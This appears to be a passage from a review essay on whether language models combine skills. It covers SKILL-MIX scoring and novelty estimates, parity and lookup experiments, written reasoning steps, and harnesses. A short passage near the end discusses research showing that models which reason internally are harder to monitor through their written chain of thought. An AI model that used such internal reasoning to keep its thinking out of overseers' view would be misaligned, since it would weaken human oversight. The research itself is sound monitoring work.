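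Researchers often try to separate these possibilities by giving the original model many more attempts. If it eventually solves the same problems as the trained model, training has probably only made good answers more frequent. Ma and Anand saw this pattern when they applied reinforcement learning to a model that had seen 100 two-operation examples. The trained model led the original by 2.1 percentage points at 64 attempts, but the lead had disappeared by 512. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite on chains of five functions, where the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. They regard this as clear evidence of a new skill. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report a similar result for a transformer whose entire pretraining data they knew. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems that the original rarely solved even with far more attempts.

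A lead that grows with the number of attempts is weaker evidence that training taught the model to combine skills than it seems, because improvements at each step multiply along a chain. Suppose the original model gets each of five steps right 20 per cent of the time, and training raises this to 60 per cent. With one attempt, its success rate on the whole chain rises from 0.03 to 8 per cent. With 1,024 attempts, it rises from 28 to almost 100 per cent. The lead grows from 8 percentage points to 72, although training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

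It is also hard to interpret how widely the gains spread. In Ma and Anand's experiment, success was still rising at 250 examples, and the model solved more than two-thirds of the tasks that ended in one particular operation but none of those that ended in a crop. That looks like gradual learning of particular combinations. LLaMA-2's gains extended to skills it had never practised combining, which could happen if practice had brought out an existing ability or created a new general skill.

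A better test would leave the model unchanged. If a clearer prompt or a few worked examples raised scores on three skills as much as training does, the model must already have been able to combine them. An experiment in *Skill Neologisms* comes close to this. The researchers taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct one made-up word for modus ponens and another for statistical syllogism, two forms of argument that it handled badly. The training texts for each word included other skills, but never the other form of argument. When the prompt contained both words, the model usually used both forms in one short text. Since only the vectors for the two words had changed, the model must already have been able to combine such skills once it had learned each one well. But the test consisted of just 50 requests, and the two forms of argument are much more alike than, for example, applying a tax rule and writing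 a rhyme.

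## Are the combinations really new to the model?

All six explanations assume that models succeed on combinations absent from training. In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the training data and could check this. Nobody outside OpenAI can check it for GPT-4, because the company has not published the model's training text. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how often the combinations in their *SKILL-MIX* test could occur in a large collection of text, and concluded that GPT-4 had produced new ones. Their conclusion is uncertain for five skills and better supported for six, but even with six, the topic may be the only new element.

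### How SKILL-MIX works

The 101 skills include metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). Yu and colleagues left out skills that occur in almost any text and some that are hard to combine with others, such as situational irony, so the list favours skills that mix well. The 100 topics, such as sewing, dueling and beekeeping, are words that each appear about once in every million words of English. The researchers published only ten skills and ten topics to stop developers from training models for the test.

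For each task, a program draws k skills and one topic at random. The model being tested receives a definition and an example of each skill, writes a short text that uses them all, and may then revise it. The final version can have at most k − 1 sentences. A second model awards one point for each skill shown and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the sentence limit, for a maximum of k + 3. It grades every text three times and decides each point by majority vote. The tested model makes three attempts at each task, and only the best counts.

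One task asked for a text about dueling that used four skills. GPT-4 wrote as a renowned duelist who calls the duel a "dance with steel" (metaphor) and says victory is as certain as an object's fall (everyday physics). The duelist claims to be nimble because most renowned duelists are (statistical syllogism), and says that only uneven ground could cause a defeat (self-serving bias). The text was four sentences long, one over the limit, but GPT-4 cut it to three when asked to check. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to complete such a task.

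GPT-4 earned full marks on the following percentages of tasks in 2023, with GPT-4 also doing the marking.

| Scoring | k = 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| No point for a skill that the text mentions by name | 91 | 63 | 45 | 24 | 19 |
| The same, counting only tasks without common skills | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |

The second row excludes texts that say, for example, that someone's self-serving bias was evident. The third excludes every task with any of the 17 skills that occur in at least 5 per cent of ordinary short texts. If it uses the same 100 draws as the other rows, as its description suggests, only about 39 would qualify at k = 5 and 32 at k = 6. The 12 per cent at k = 5 would then represent about five successful tasks, and the 8 per cent at k = 6 two or three.

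### Problems with the marking

The choice of marker greatly changes the scores. With LLaMA-2-70B marking under the original rules, GPT-4 scored 63 per cent at k = 5 instead of 36. LLaMA-2-70B also favoured the smaller LLaMA-2 models, and Yu and colleagues noticed a weaker bias of the same kind among OpenAI's models. GPT-4 may also be biased when it marks its own work. If it misunderstands a form of argument, it may make a mistake as a writer and then miss it as a marker. Arora told Quanta Magazine that GPT-4 can mark its own work fairly because it does not remember writing it, but this kind of bias does not depend on memory.

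Human marking was not clearly better. Five researchers marked five of GPT-4's texts at k = 4, and their average marks differed from GPT-4's by about as much as they differed from one another. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 is a reasonable marker. Still, small errors matter when a text needs every point. If a marker wrongly withheld each point one time in 20, a flawless text with six skills would get full marks only 63 per cent of the time. People were also stricter about the point for making sense, which the models gave to more than 90 per cent of texts.

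*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) more broadly criticises tests marked by language models. Checking many requirements at once is itself a task that combines many parts, so the marker is least reliable on the tasks where the models under test fail most.

### Newer models and a successor test

Recent papers have mostly used *SKILL-MIX* on small models. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to pairs of one literary and one rhetorical skill. Given a few examples in the prompt, Llama 2-7B scored 4 per cent and the newer Qwen 2.5-7B scored 35 per cent. *Skill Neologisms* used GPT-5 for marking but tested a model with only 3 billion parameters.

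Vasileva's test covers much stronger models and doesn't use a language model to mark the answers. Each task sets between one and 12 requirements for a text, drawn from 36 types that a program can check. For example, a model might have to write an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters and no letter "e". Another program rejects combinations that are impossible to satisfy. Each of the 15 models had one attempt per task.

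GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, meeting every requirement at least half the time when given up to six. Claude 4.7 Opus managed this with up to five, and 12 of the models managed it with two at most. Giving a model five attempts let it handle only one or two more requirements, and having it plan the text beforehand did not let it handle any more.

Models met each requirement less often as the number of requirements grew. On average, a model met a given requirement about 72 per cent of the time when it was the only one and 41 per cent of the time when there were eight. It met all eight 5.7 per cent of the time. Vasileva found that failures on different requirements were almost independent, and concludes that the success rate on the whole task is roughly the product of the success rates on its parts. But a model that met each of eight requirements independently 41 per cent of the time would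 meet all eight less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Presumably a few strong models account for most of the 5.7 per cent. Near-independence also doesn't explain why each requirement becomes harder to meet when there are more of them, and a theory of combination has to explain that part of the decline.

These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4's from 2023, because avoiding a letter is a very different kind of skill from using a metaphor, and no simple program can check for a metaphor. There is also no estimate of how often the test's combinations occur in training text.

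### The novelty estimate

Yu and colleagues made such an estimate from three quantities. Let p_s be the average share of short texts that show a given skill, p_t the average share that are on a given topic, and L the number of sentences in the training text, which they use as the number of short texts. If skills and topics occur independently, a combination of k skills and a topic occurs on average at most

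p_s^k · p_t · L

times. In the worst case for GPT-4, every one of these occurrences shows a different combination, and GPT-4 succeeds on all of those combinations. The share of its successes that could be repeats is then the number above divided by its success rate. Yu and colleagues require this share to be less than two-thirds, so that more than a third of the successes must be new. A model therefore passes if

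success rate > 1.5 · p_s^k · p_t · L

They based their estimates on RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens with just under 50 billion sentences. GPT-4 judged whether random three-sentence extracts showed a given skill or were on a given topic. After removing the 17 common skills, they estimated that p_s was at most 0.0144 and p_t at most 0.0022, each with 95 per cent confidence.

| Skills combined (k) | Average occurrences of a combination | Success rate needed | GPT-4's rate |
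| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4.7 | Over 100% | 48% |
| 5 | 0.068 | 10% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.00098 | 0.15% | 8% |

No model could pass with four skills, however good it was. With five, up to 57 per cent of GPT-4's successes could be repeats of combinations it had seen in training. With six, that limit falls to about 1 per cent.

### How much error the estimate can stand

The formula raises p_s to the power k, so small errors in p_s grow. If p_s were 10 per cent higher, the rate needed at k = 5 would rise by a factor of 1.1^5, or 1.61, to 16 per cent. GPT-4 would then fail, and an increase in p_s of just over 3 per cent would be enough to cause this. At k = 6, a 10 per cent increase in p_s raises the rate needed only to 0.26 per cent, and p_s would have to almost double before GPT-4 failed.

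The value 0.0144 is already at the upper end of its range, so sampling error is unlikely to have made it too low. GPT-4's score is less certain. If it comes from about five successes in 41 tasks, the true rate could be between 5 and 26 per cent.

The length of the texts is a larger problem. The researchers measured p_s on extracts of three sentences, but GPT-4 could use four sentences at k = 5 and five at k = 6. Longer texts have room for more skills. If the chance of finding a skill grows in proportion to length, the success rate needed rises to 43 per cent at k = 5 and 3.2 per cent at k = 6.

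GPT-4's training text may also have been much larger than RedPajama. In his 2023 talk, Arora assumed a size of about 10 trillion, presumably tokens. With the same density of sentences, that would raise the requirement to 85 per cent at k = 5 and 1.2 per cent at k = 6. The result for six skills holds under either correction alone, but the two together raise the requirement to 26 per cent, well above GPT-4's 8 per cent.

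The formula also assumes that skills occur independently. Yu and colleagues checked this only for pairs, because checking larger sets takes far more computation. Some of their skills are related. For example, they define the fallacy "accident" as a misuse of a statistical syllogism. Larger sets can be far from independent even when pairs are nearly independent. Suppose that one text in a thousand is dense argumentative prose in which every skill has a 10 per cent chance of appearing. An average pair would then occur together only about 3.5 per cent more often than if skills were independent, which would be easy to miss. Sets of six would occur about 113 times as often as if skills were independent, and the success rate needed at k = 6 would be about 17 per cent.

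Nobody has measured how common such prose is. But the estimate also assumes that GPT-4 succeeds on every combination in its training text, which is very unlikely, and this makes the estimate too strict on GPT-4. GPT-4 probably did produce some combinations of six skills and a topic that its training text lacked, but the calculation does not guarantee this, although Yu and colleagues say it does.

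### New combinations with familiar neighbours

A new combination can still differ very little from familiar ones. The same frequencies give a rough estimate of how many training texts resemble a typical six-skill task.

| Skills shared with the task | Texts on any topic | Texts on the same topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All six | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| At least five | 190 | 0.4 |
| At least four | 32,000 | 71 |
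| At least three | 3 million | 6,600 |

The top row shows how much the result depends on the topic. If the topic is ignored, a set of six skills could occur 0.4 times on average in RedPajama, and a model would need a success rate of 67 per cent to pass. GPT-4's successes may therefore all have used sets of six skills that occur together somewhere in its training text, but in texts on other topics. With seven skills, the sets would be new for any model that succeeded about 1 per cent of the time.

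Whether the training data contained similar texts matters because the theories disagree about what a model can do with them. If GPT-4 had seen the same six skills combined in a text about gardening, it might produce the version about dueling by matching the pattern and replacing the subject. That would take some work, because a metaphor about roses rarely works for swords and the argument needs new premises. It would still be a smaller achievement than combining six skills that had never appeared together in the training data, but *SKILL-MIX* counts both as equally new.

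A better test would compare combinations that have many close neighbours in the training text with ones that have few, while keeping the individual skills equally familiar. The *SKILL-MIX* scores hint that close neighbours help. Leaving out common skills made no difference with up to four skills but halved GPT-4's score with five or six. However, uncommon skills are probably also harder on their own, and the scores for five or six skills come from only a few successes.

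### Putting skills side by side

Under Arora and Goyal's theory, a model combines two skills even if it uses them in unrelated paragraphs. *SKILL-MIX* is stricter, because the skills have to fit into one short text that makes sense. But the sentence limit gets easier to meet as the number of skills, k, grows. With six skills, only one of the five sentences has to contain two of them. Some skills also hardly need to interact with the rest. A red herring is irrelevant by definition, and GPT-4 produced one by suddenly asking about birdsong in a text about sewing.

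The prompt also names and defines the skills, so the model doesn't have to recognise which ones a problem calls for. An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, instead used ordinary problems in arithmetic, algebra and dates. When a model failed, they gave it the result of the first step, then of the second, and so on, until it succeeded or only the last step remained. One model could not work out a farmer's income from selling eggs when told how many eggs she used. It succeeded when also told how many were left to sell, so it could multiply, but not subtract and then multiply.

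All six models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, solved more problems with this help. An and colleagues regard such cases as gaps in combining skills. Some may have a simpler explanation, because a model that is given the result of a step can't make a mistake on that step. A model that makes independent errors at each step would improve in the same way.

Invention tasks suggest that integrating two ideas is harder than finding connections between them. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025, revised 2026), Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues gave 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, pairs of unrelated things. One task was to link the two by a chain of facts, such as one from radio to the Milky Way through a song about Van Gogh. Another was to draw an analogy between them. The third was to blend them into a new concept with features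 of both and some of its own. One model blended Adam Smith with bacteria to get a "market colony" that specialises through division of labour and spreads its practices by contagion.

Scores for blends were 10 to 16 percentage points lower than for the other two tasks. Even the strongest models had trouble finding an abstract idea that the two things being blended shared and building something coherent on it. The 75 people who took the test also found blending hardest and scored below nearly every model, so the weakness was not specific to machines.

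The models' inventions were also less original than they looked, since about one in five shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same item. Models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to overlap as models from different companies, which suggests that similar training leads to similar answers. Many models can therefore give the same answer even when it does not appear in the training text.

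### Testing the doubling prediction

Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that k doubles, at the same level of competence, when a model and its training data both grow tenfold. Quanta Magazine reported that models in the *SKILL-MIX* tests behaved "almost exactly as expected". The scores rise with model size, but they are a poor test of whether k doubles. The table shows the percentage of tasks with full marks under the original scoring.

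| Model | Marked by GPT-4 (k = 2, 3, 4) | Marked by LLaMA-2-70B (k = 2, 3, 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5, 0, 0 | 53, 33, 13 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 22, 5, 2 | 63, 33, 33 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 28, 2, 0 | 90, 47, 40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53, 20, 8 | 77, 53, 33 |
| GPT-4 | 94, 68, 52 | 90, 87, 57 |

The three LLaMA-2 models differ tenfold in size but had the same training data, so the theory does not predict a full doubling in the number of skills they can combine. With 2 trillion training tokens, the Chinchilla formula implies that the smallest model has about 1.4 times the excess loss of the largest. The largest should then handle three skills about as well as the smallest handles two. The scores fit this prediction well when LLaMA-2-70B is the grader (47 and 53 per cent). They also fit when GPT-4 is the grader (2 and 5 per cent), since both are close to zero. But LLaMA-2-70B's more generous marks,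 with only 30 tasks per score, would also be roughly compatible with a doubling to four skills.

The two OpenAI models match the prediction closely. With GPT-4 as the grader, GPT-3.5 scored 53 per cent with two skills and GPT-4 scored 52 per cent with four. OpenAI has not said how large either model is or how much text it trained them on, so it is unclear whether doubling the number of skills took a tenfold increase in scale, a hundredfold one or better training.

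Training methods alone can have a larger effect than size. Xwin-LM-70B, which is built on LLaMA-2 of the same size, scored 22 per cent with three skills, compared with 2 per cent for LLaMA-2-70B. Its answers suggest that its developers trained it partly on ChatGPT's output. Zhao and colleagues produced a similar effect by training a smaller LLaMA-2 model to combine skills. The difference between Llama 2-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B also arose without any increase in size.

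Testing the factor of two would require a series of models, each with ten times the size and training data of the last, all trained in the same way and marked by the same reliable grader. Even a perfect match would not establish Arora and Goyal's account, because halving the error on each part also roughly doubles the number of parts a model can get right. *CreativeBench* (2026) offers only general support for the link with scale, reporting that scaling improves the combining of ideas from distant fields more than it improves exploration away from standard solutions.

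### The dispute over stochastic parrots

Yu and colleagues presented their result as evidence that GPT-4 is more than a "stochastic parrot". The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and others, who used it for a system that combines pieces of text it has seen "without any reference to meaning". To make the idea testable, Yu and colleagues counted a model as more than a parrot if it correctly used combinations of skills and topic that were absent from its training text.

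Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine that the method was the most rigorous he had seen for showing that GPT-4 was much more than a stochastic parrot. Sébastien Bubeck argued that a model that can combine any four of a thousand skills must be generalising, and called this "the essence of creativity". Yasaman Bahri of Google DeepMind praised the automatic marking as simple and elegant.

In the same year as *SKILL-MIX*, Dziri and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from failures at multiplication and puzzles, arguing that GPT-4 and similar models match fragments of solved problems. The two results are compatible, because a model can recombine fragments well enough to write a new paragraph about dueling and still fail at a long calculation, where one mistake ruins the answer. Arora said that his work concerns originality, not accuracy.

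The main weakness of the claim is its definition. A system that stitches together pieces of text will produce combinations nobody has written before, so novelty alone does not show that it goes beyond what Bender and her co-authors described. The requirement that every skill be used correctly is a better test, because careless stitching would rarely produce five sentences on a set topic that contain a valid argument, an apt metaphor and correct uses of four other skills. GPT-4's successes therefore count against the idea that it joins phrases haphazardly. They are much weaker evidence about whether it uses those phrases to refer to anything, since a marker who sees only the text cannot tell.

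## How many combinations must be seen, and do written steps reduce the number?

A model may need to see a great many combinations before it succeeds on new ones. In experiments with small networks, the share needed has ranged from 2 to 33 per cent of the possible combinations. Most of this variation comes from what the researchers counted and how much the steps had in common. Making a model write out its steps greatly reduces the number needed in some tasks, but some failures remain.

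### Why the published numbers differ

| Test | Unit counted | Possible | In training | Share | Accuracy on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity, 7 hidden digits out of 15 | Rule | 6,435 | 122 | 2% | Over 95% |
| SCAN, commands chosen at random | Input | 20,910 | 840 | 4% | 93% |
| Two-step lookup, 50 symbols | Input | 61,000 | 20,000 | 33% | About 99% |

The parity result comes from Abedsoltan and colleagues and the lookup result from Chang and colleagues. Each parity item is a rule about which digits of a string matter, and the model could see that rule applied to thousands of strings. With 32,768 binary strings of 15 digits, the 122 rules allow up to 4 million pairs of a rule and a string. Each of the 20,000 lookup items is a single input, and all of them follow one rule. Parity training may well have used more inputs than lookup training.

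The parity model also had to apply rules it had never seen, whereas the lookup model had to apply one fixed rule to new inputs. Pruthi and colleagues draw this distinction between their tests, which use new sequences of functions, and those of Chang and colleagues. So a low figure for one kind of test doesn't contradict a high figure for the other.

Another difference is that the parity model trained on intermediate results and the lookup model never saw any. We can estimate how much this matters. Each of the two lookup tables has 1,750 familiar entries, and a random training example uses one entry from each. After N examples, the chance that a particular entry has not yet come up is about e^(−N/1750). A test input needs one entry from each table, so a learner who could see the intermediate results and simply copied down the entries would fail on a share of about

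2e^(−N/1750)

This falls to 1 per cent at about 9,300 examples, so hiding the intermediate results roughly doubles the number of examples needed at this size. This factor grows with the number of symbols, and would be almost nine at 10,000 symbols if the measured trend continued.

Even 9,300 is a large number for a two-step task. It is this large because the random tables have 3,500 unrelated entries. In parity, every step updates a running answer in the same way, using one more digit, and the learner only has to find out which digit. The SCAN figure is also a count of single inputs, but SCAN's words follow regular rules ("twice" repeats whatever comes before it), and 4 per cent of the commands were enough.

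Language has parts of both kinds. Facts about who wrote which book are like a random table. Putting a sentence into the past tense or summarising a paragraph is much more like parity, because the same operation applies to almost any text. So a model may need little practice to combine its operations, but a lot of text to learn the facts it applies them to.

### Which combinations are left out

All of these figures assume that researchers picked the training combinations at random. Abedsoltan and colleagues also tried leaving out particular ones, using strings of ten digits with three hidden digits. There are 120 such rules. If each rule lists its digits from left to right, as the paper's examples do, the two experiments looked like this:

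| Left out of training | Rules removed | Rules left | Accuracy on the removed rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every rule with both the 4th and 6th digits | 8 | 112 | 96.2% |
| Every rule with the 5th digit in the middle | 20 | 100 | 45.6% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model learned nothing about the second group. It had trained on 100 rules, more than the 80 or so that the theorem about shared steps requires when the rules are random. But the theorem depends on every option appearing at every step, and here one option was missing from one step. In the first experiment, by contrast, the 4th and 6th digits each appeared in all their usual places, but never together.

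The model had also seen the 5th digit at the start or end of 16 rules. A person who had learned to include that digit as the first step would know how to include it as the second, since the operation is the same. The transformer had apparently learned a separate version of the operation for each step. It failed when training omitted a position, though omitting a pair did little harm.

Pruthi and colleagues replaced this all-or-nothing test with a graded measure. For each position in a chain of functions, they used the KL divergence to measure how much the mix of functions in the test chains differed from the mix in training. Accuracy fell steadily as the divergence rose, whether or not the models wrote out their steps.

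Networks that encode the distance between two symbols performed better than networks that encode each symbol's position from the start, especially when the functions were random one-to-one tables. So part of the problem is how transformers encode position. Changing which functions were adjacent did less harm. With the random tables, accuracy held up unless the changes were extreme, which agrees fairly well with the missing-pair result.

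This also helps explain failures on longer problems. Models that wrote out their steps did well on chains close to the length they had trained on and much worse on others. Changing the length puts functions in unfamiliar positions, so a test of length also partly tests position.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained image generators from scratch on simple drawings and measured their accuracy automatically. It fixed the total at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images and varied how many of 32 colour-shape combinations those images covered. Covering more combinations raised accuracy on the ones left out of training, even though each covered combination then had fewer images. Adding images of the same combinations brought no consistent gain.

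They then varied the number of shapes and colours, with about 15,000 images each time.

| Colours seen with each shape, on average | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | About 40% |
| 4 | 59% to 100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

Six colours are three-quarters of a palette of eight but only three-eighths of a palette of 16. If each shape must be seen with a fixed number of colours, rather than a fixed share of them, the number of combinations needed grows in proportion to the number of shapes, and the required share shrinks as the palette grows. A model learning a large set of skills would then need to see only a small share of their combinations. But Sethi and colleagues tried only two palettes, and a pair of simple visual properties is about the easiest combination there is.

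Some pairs needed more coverage than others. For an object's position and angle, accuracy on the angle rose from 6 per cent at a quarter coverage to 74 per cent at a half and 100 per cent at three-quarters. For shape and number of objects, more coverage didn't help, and shape accuracy was still only 10 per cent at the highest coverage. In most of those images the model failed to keep the objects apart, and the automatic check counted touching objects as one, so the score may understate what the model had learned.

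### What written steps change

Parity shows most clearly why writing out steps can help. If the model gives only the final answer, it has to find a rule with k hidden digits out of d by making one choice among C(d,k) possibilities. If it gives a running answer after each digit, it makes k separate choices among d digits instead. With 15 digits, seven of them hidden, that means seven choices among 15 rather than one choice among 6,435.

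In the theorem's terms, D falls from 6,435 to 15 and T rises from 1 to 7, so the number of training rules required falls from about 86,000, which is more than exist, to 139. The experiments showed the same pattern. Even in the simplest case, with two hidden digits out of ten and only 45 possible rules, models without a running answer stayed close to chance on unseen rules, however many other rules they had trained on, while models with one became almost perfect.

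The models that failed had enough information to identify the right rule. A wrong rule has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing with any one example, so the chance that any of the 6,434 wrong rules agrees with all 40 examples in a prompt is about one in 170 million. A computer could find the right rule by checking them all. The running answer makes the search easier, because each step then has only 15 candidates, and seven examples single out the right one about 90 per cent of the time.

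There is evidence that the transformers searched digit by digit. In tasks with three hidden digits, Abedsoltan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the digit in use from the network's internal vectors as the network wrote each part of the running answer. The classifier was right 91 to 100 per cent of the time. We would expect this if the network worked out one step of the rule at a time, though it doesn't prove that the network relied on the information the classifier found.

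Pruthi and colleagues found just as large a gap when they used six random one-to-one tables as functions. Models that wrote every intermediate result were nearly perfect on unseen sequences of two to six tables, while models that gave only the final answer scored zero at every length.

Yet similar models without written steps sometimes did very well on other functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels. Pruthi and colleagues traced this to test sequences that give the same results as sequences seen in training. For example, finding the most common letter and then sorting gives the same result as sorting first, so a model that has learned one order can also answer correctly for the other. With sequences of six functions, accuracy was 4 per cent when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70 per cent when all of them did.

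They counted two chains as equivalent if both gave the same output for at least 1 per cent of strings. The result depends on this low threshold. When they required agreement on 95 per cent of strings instead, models scored 84 per cent on chains that supposedly had no equivalent in training. Partial overlaps with training chains evidently produced most of that apparent success.

The same thing happened when Pruthi and colleagues gave Llama3-8B extra training in predicting the output of real programs. Accuracy on new programs rose substantially when the training included other programs that did the same job, but hardly at all when it did not. Ma and Anand found that even ten times as many two-step training examples did not help a model if each had a one-step shortcut. Counts of "unseen combinations" can therefore be misleading, since some test items are not really new and some training examples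 can be solved without combining anything.

In the lookup tasks, the required number of examples grew more slowly when models wrote out the steps. Without written steps, the number for a three-step chain grew like v^2.58, where v is the number of symbols. When Chang and colleagues trained models to write each intermediate result, the exponent fell to 1.76. Ten times as many symbols would then require about 58 times as many examples instead of 380. The exponents for chains of two, three and five steps also became nearly identical, because writing the steps turned one long problem into several short ones.

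The figure of 1.76 can't hold as v grows, because even a perfect reasoner needs about v² examples to learn a random table. It is probably below 2 because the researchers tried only a limited range of sizes. The drop from 2.58 is still large enough to be convincing.

Written steps helped much less with tasks in which one input matters twice, such as finding an author's age when a book came out. A model that writes "Orwell" as its first step writes the same name for *1984* and *Animal Farm*, but the title is still available to it in the next step. Chang and colleagues found that the model's internal vectors for the intermediate result still depended partly on the input that matters twice. They suggest this is because the two titles are still not interchangeable.

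All of these models learned from examples in which someone had already divided the task correctly. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* examines more generally when dividing a problem makes it easier to learn. It studies machines that update their state with each symbol they read. Keeping a running answer for parity is about the simplest case. In its method, the learner repeatedly breaks longer sequences into shorter ones.

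Language models also don't always use the steps they write. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models often gave invalid working with correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, and did so more often on harder problems. The set-up gave the models no incentive to hide their working. A correct answer after a list of steps is therefore weak evidence that the model combined those steps to reach it.

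### Combining without writing anything down

If a model can reach the right answer despite invalid written steps, it must be doing some of the calculation internally. The amount it can do is limited because a transformer passes each word through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. When a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them.

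Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved a limit of this sort for a single layer in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). To find the birthplace of Ann's mother, one must first identify her mother. A single layer has to fetch everything at once, so it can't identify the mother first and would have to carry information about every possible birthplace. If there are too many birthplaces for the layer's capacity, errors are unavoidable.

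Real models have dozens of layers, so the proof doesn't rule out their answering two-step questions. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites newer work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that bounds how much step-by-step computation a whole transformer can do without writing it down. A long enough chain must exceed such a bound. But limited depth is unlikely to explain the failures of Pruthi and colleagues' models on chains of just two tables, and networks with 12 layers showed much the same pattern as those with three.

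Wang, Yue and colleagues showed in *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) that short chains are possible. In grokking, a network first fits its training examples perfectly and only much later starts to get new ones right. They trained a transformer on single facts and on some of the two-step conclusions that follow from them. Long after it had memorised these, it began to answer new two-step questions correctly, and they could identify the intermediate result inside the network.

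The network could do this only with facts that had already appeared in two-step examples, not with facts it had seen only on their own. According to Wang and colleagues, the network looks up the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later ones. A fact that never served as a second step is therefore never stored in the later layers, where the network would need it. This closely resembles the missing-position result in parity, and it suggests that a model without written steps may have to learn the same fact twice.

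Chang and colleagues' lookup models also formed intermediate results, but the vectors for these results did not necessarily resemble the vector for any word in the vocabulary. Researchers often look for hidden steps by translating a model's internal vectors into the nearest words, and this method could miss such results completely.

Larger models are getting better at working without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this to lower perplexity after pretraining. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the prediction loss, so when the loss falls from 1.95 to 1.78, perplexity falls from about 7.0 to 5.9. Some changes to network design also helped. OpenAI studied this because researchers check models for dangerous behaviour partly by reading their written reasoning, which is less informative if a model can work without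 it.

The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the same link and describes the correlation as strong. It also mentions a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its results through the same layers several times. Looping would directly get around the limit on depth, since each loop allows more successive steps before the next word.

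The link with perplexity fits Arora and Goyal's view that lowering a model's loss improves its ability to combine skills, but it is far from a test of that view. A model with lower perplexity usually also stores more facts, and it may have memorised the answer to a question that a weaker model would have to work out in two steps. Its single steps are probably also more reliable. To measure combination separately, researchers would need questions whose parts every model already answers correctly and whose answers appear nowhere in the training text.

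### Letting software do the combining

Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, argue that transformers are still poor at combining skills, but that the software around the model, called a harness, can do much of the combining. A harness decides what text goes into each call to the model and what happens to the output. They argue that a good harness splits an unfamiliar task so that each call looks like something the model has seen in training.

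Suppose someone wants to know how many of 1,000 contracts contain a certain clause. The harness can send the contracts one at a time with the same short question and add up the answers. Counting the patients in 1,000 medical records who took a certain drug takes almost the same series of calls, so the second task is hardly new to a model that has learned to manage the first. With n kinds of familiar call, software can build n^k different sequences of k calls, and every call in them is still familiar to the model.

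A harness can also keep steps separate, which transformers often fail to learn to do. In the question about an author's age, one call could find the year of publication and another the author's name. A third call would receive only the name and return the year of birth, and a program would do the subtraction. The call about Orwell's birth would contain no title, so the model's answer could not depend on whether the question was about *1984* or *Animal Farm*.

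A harness does not stop errors from building up over a long series of calls. It also works only if the task can be split into separate parts. If one call handled the tax rule and another the rhyme, someone would still have to fit the rule into the rhyme.

Zhang and Khattab base their case on Recursive Language Models, a set-up in which the model divides a long task into smaller calls and combines the results. Hurley (2026) notes in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the transfer between similar tasks with a small model, Qwen3-4B. Hurley tested whether a model trained on one task would also carry over its way of combining results to a task where that way is wrong. The trained model did this no more often than the original. One difference in accuracy suggested harm, but its size changed with the random seed.

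The company Prime Intellect tested the idea on questions about images, using a harness that let models crop, enlarge and measure parts of a picture, according to the Chinese news report *研究提出 Visual Harness 视觉框架* (杨, 2026). Without the harness, larger models gave right answers more consistently, but the share of questions they solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed. With it, Qwen models solved more questions at least once, though their accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or fell slightly. The harness improved GPT-6 Luna's results on both measures when the model used the most reasoning, from 57.1 to 63.5 per cent on one attempt and from 75.4 to 82.4 per cent on at least one of eight.

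Some of that gain may have little to do with combining skills. A model loses fine detail when it encodes a whole picture, and an enlarged crop restores some of it. One could separate the two effects by giving the model the useful crops from the start and measuring how much a harness still adds.

Dividing a task is also a skill, and in a Recursive Language Model the language model still needs it. Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026), in *The Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis*, had already argued that the next large gains would come from models that learn to split tasks and manage their own calls. But *Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* found that extra structure could improve individual steps and still lower the final success rate, for instance by cutting a task into too many pieces. Harnesses that planned only the first steps and left the rest to the model sometimes did better than those that planned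 every step.
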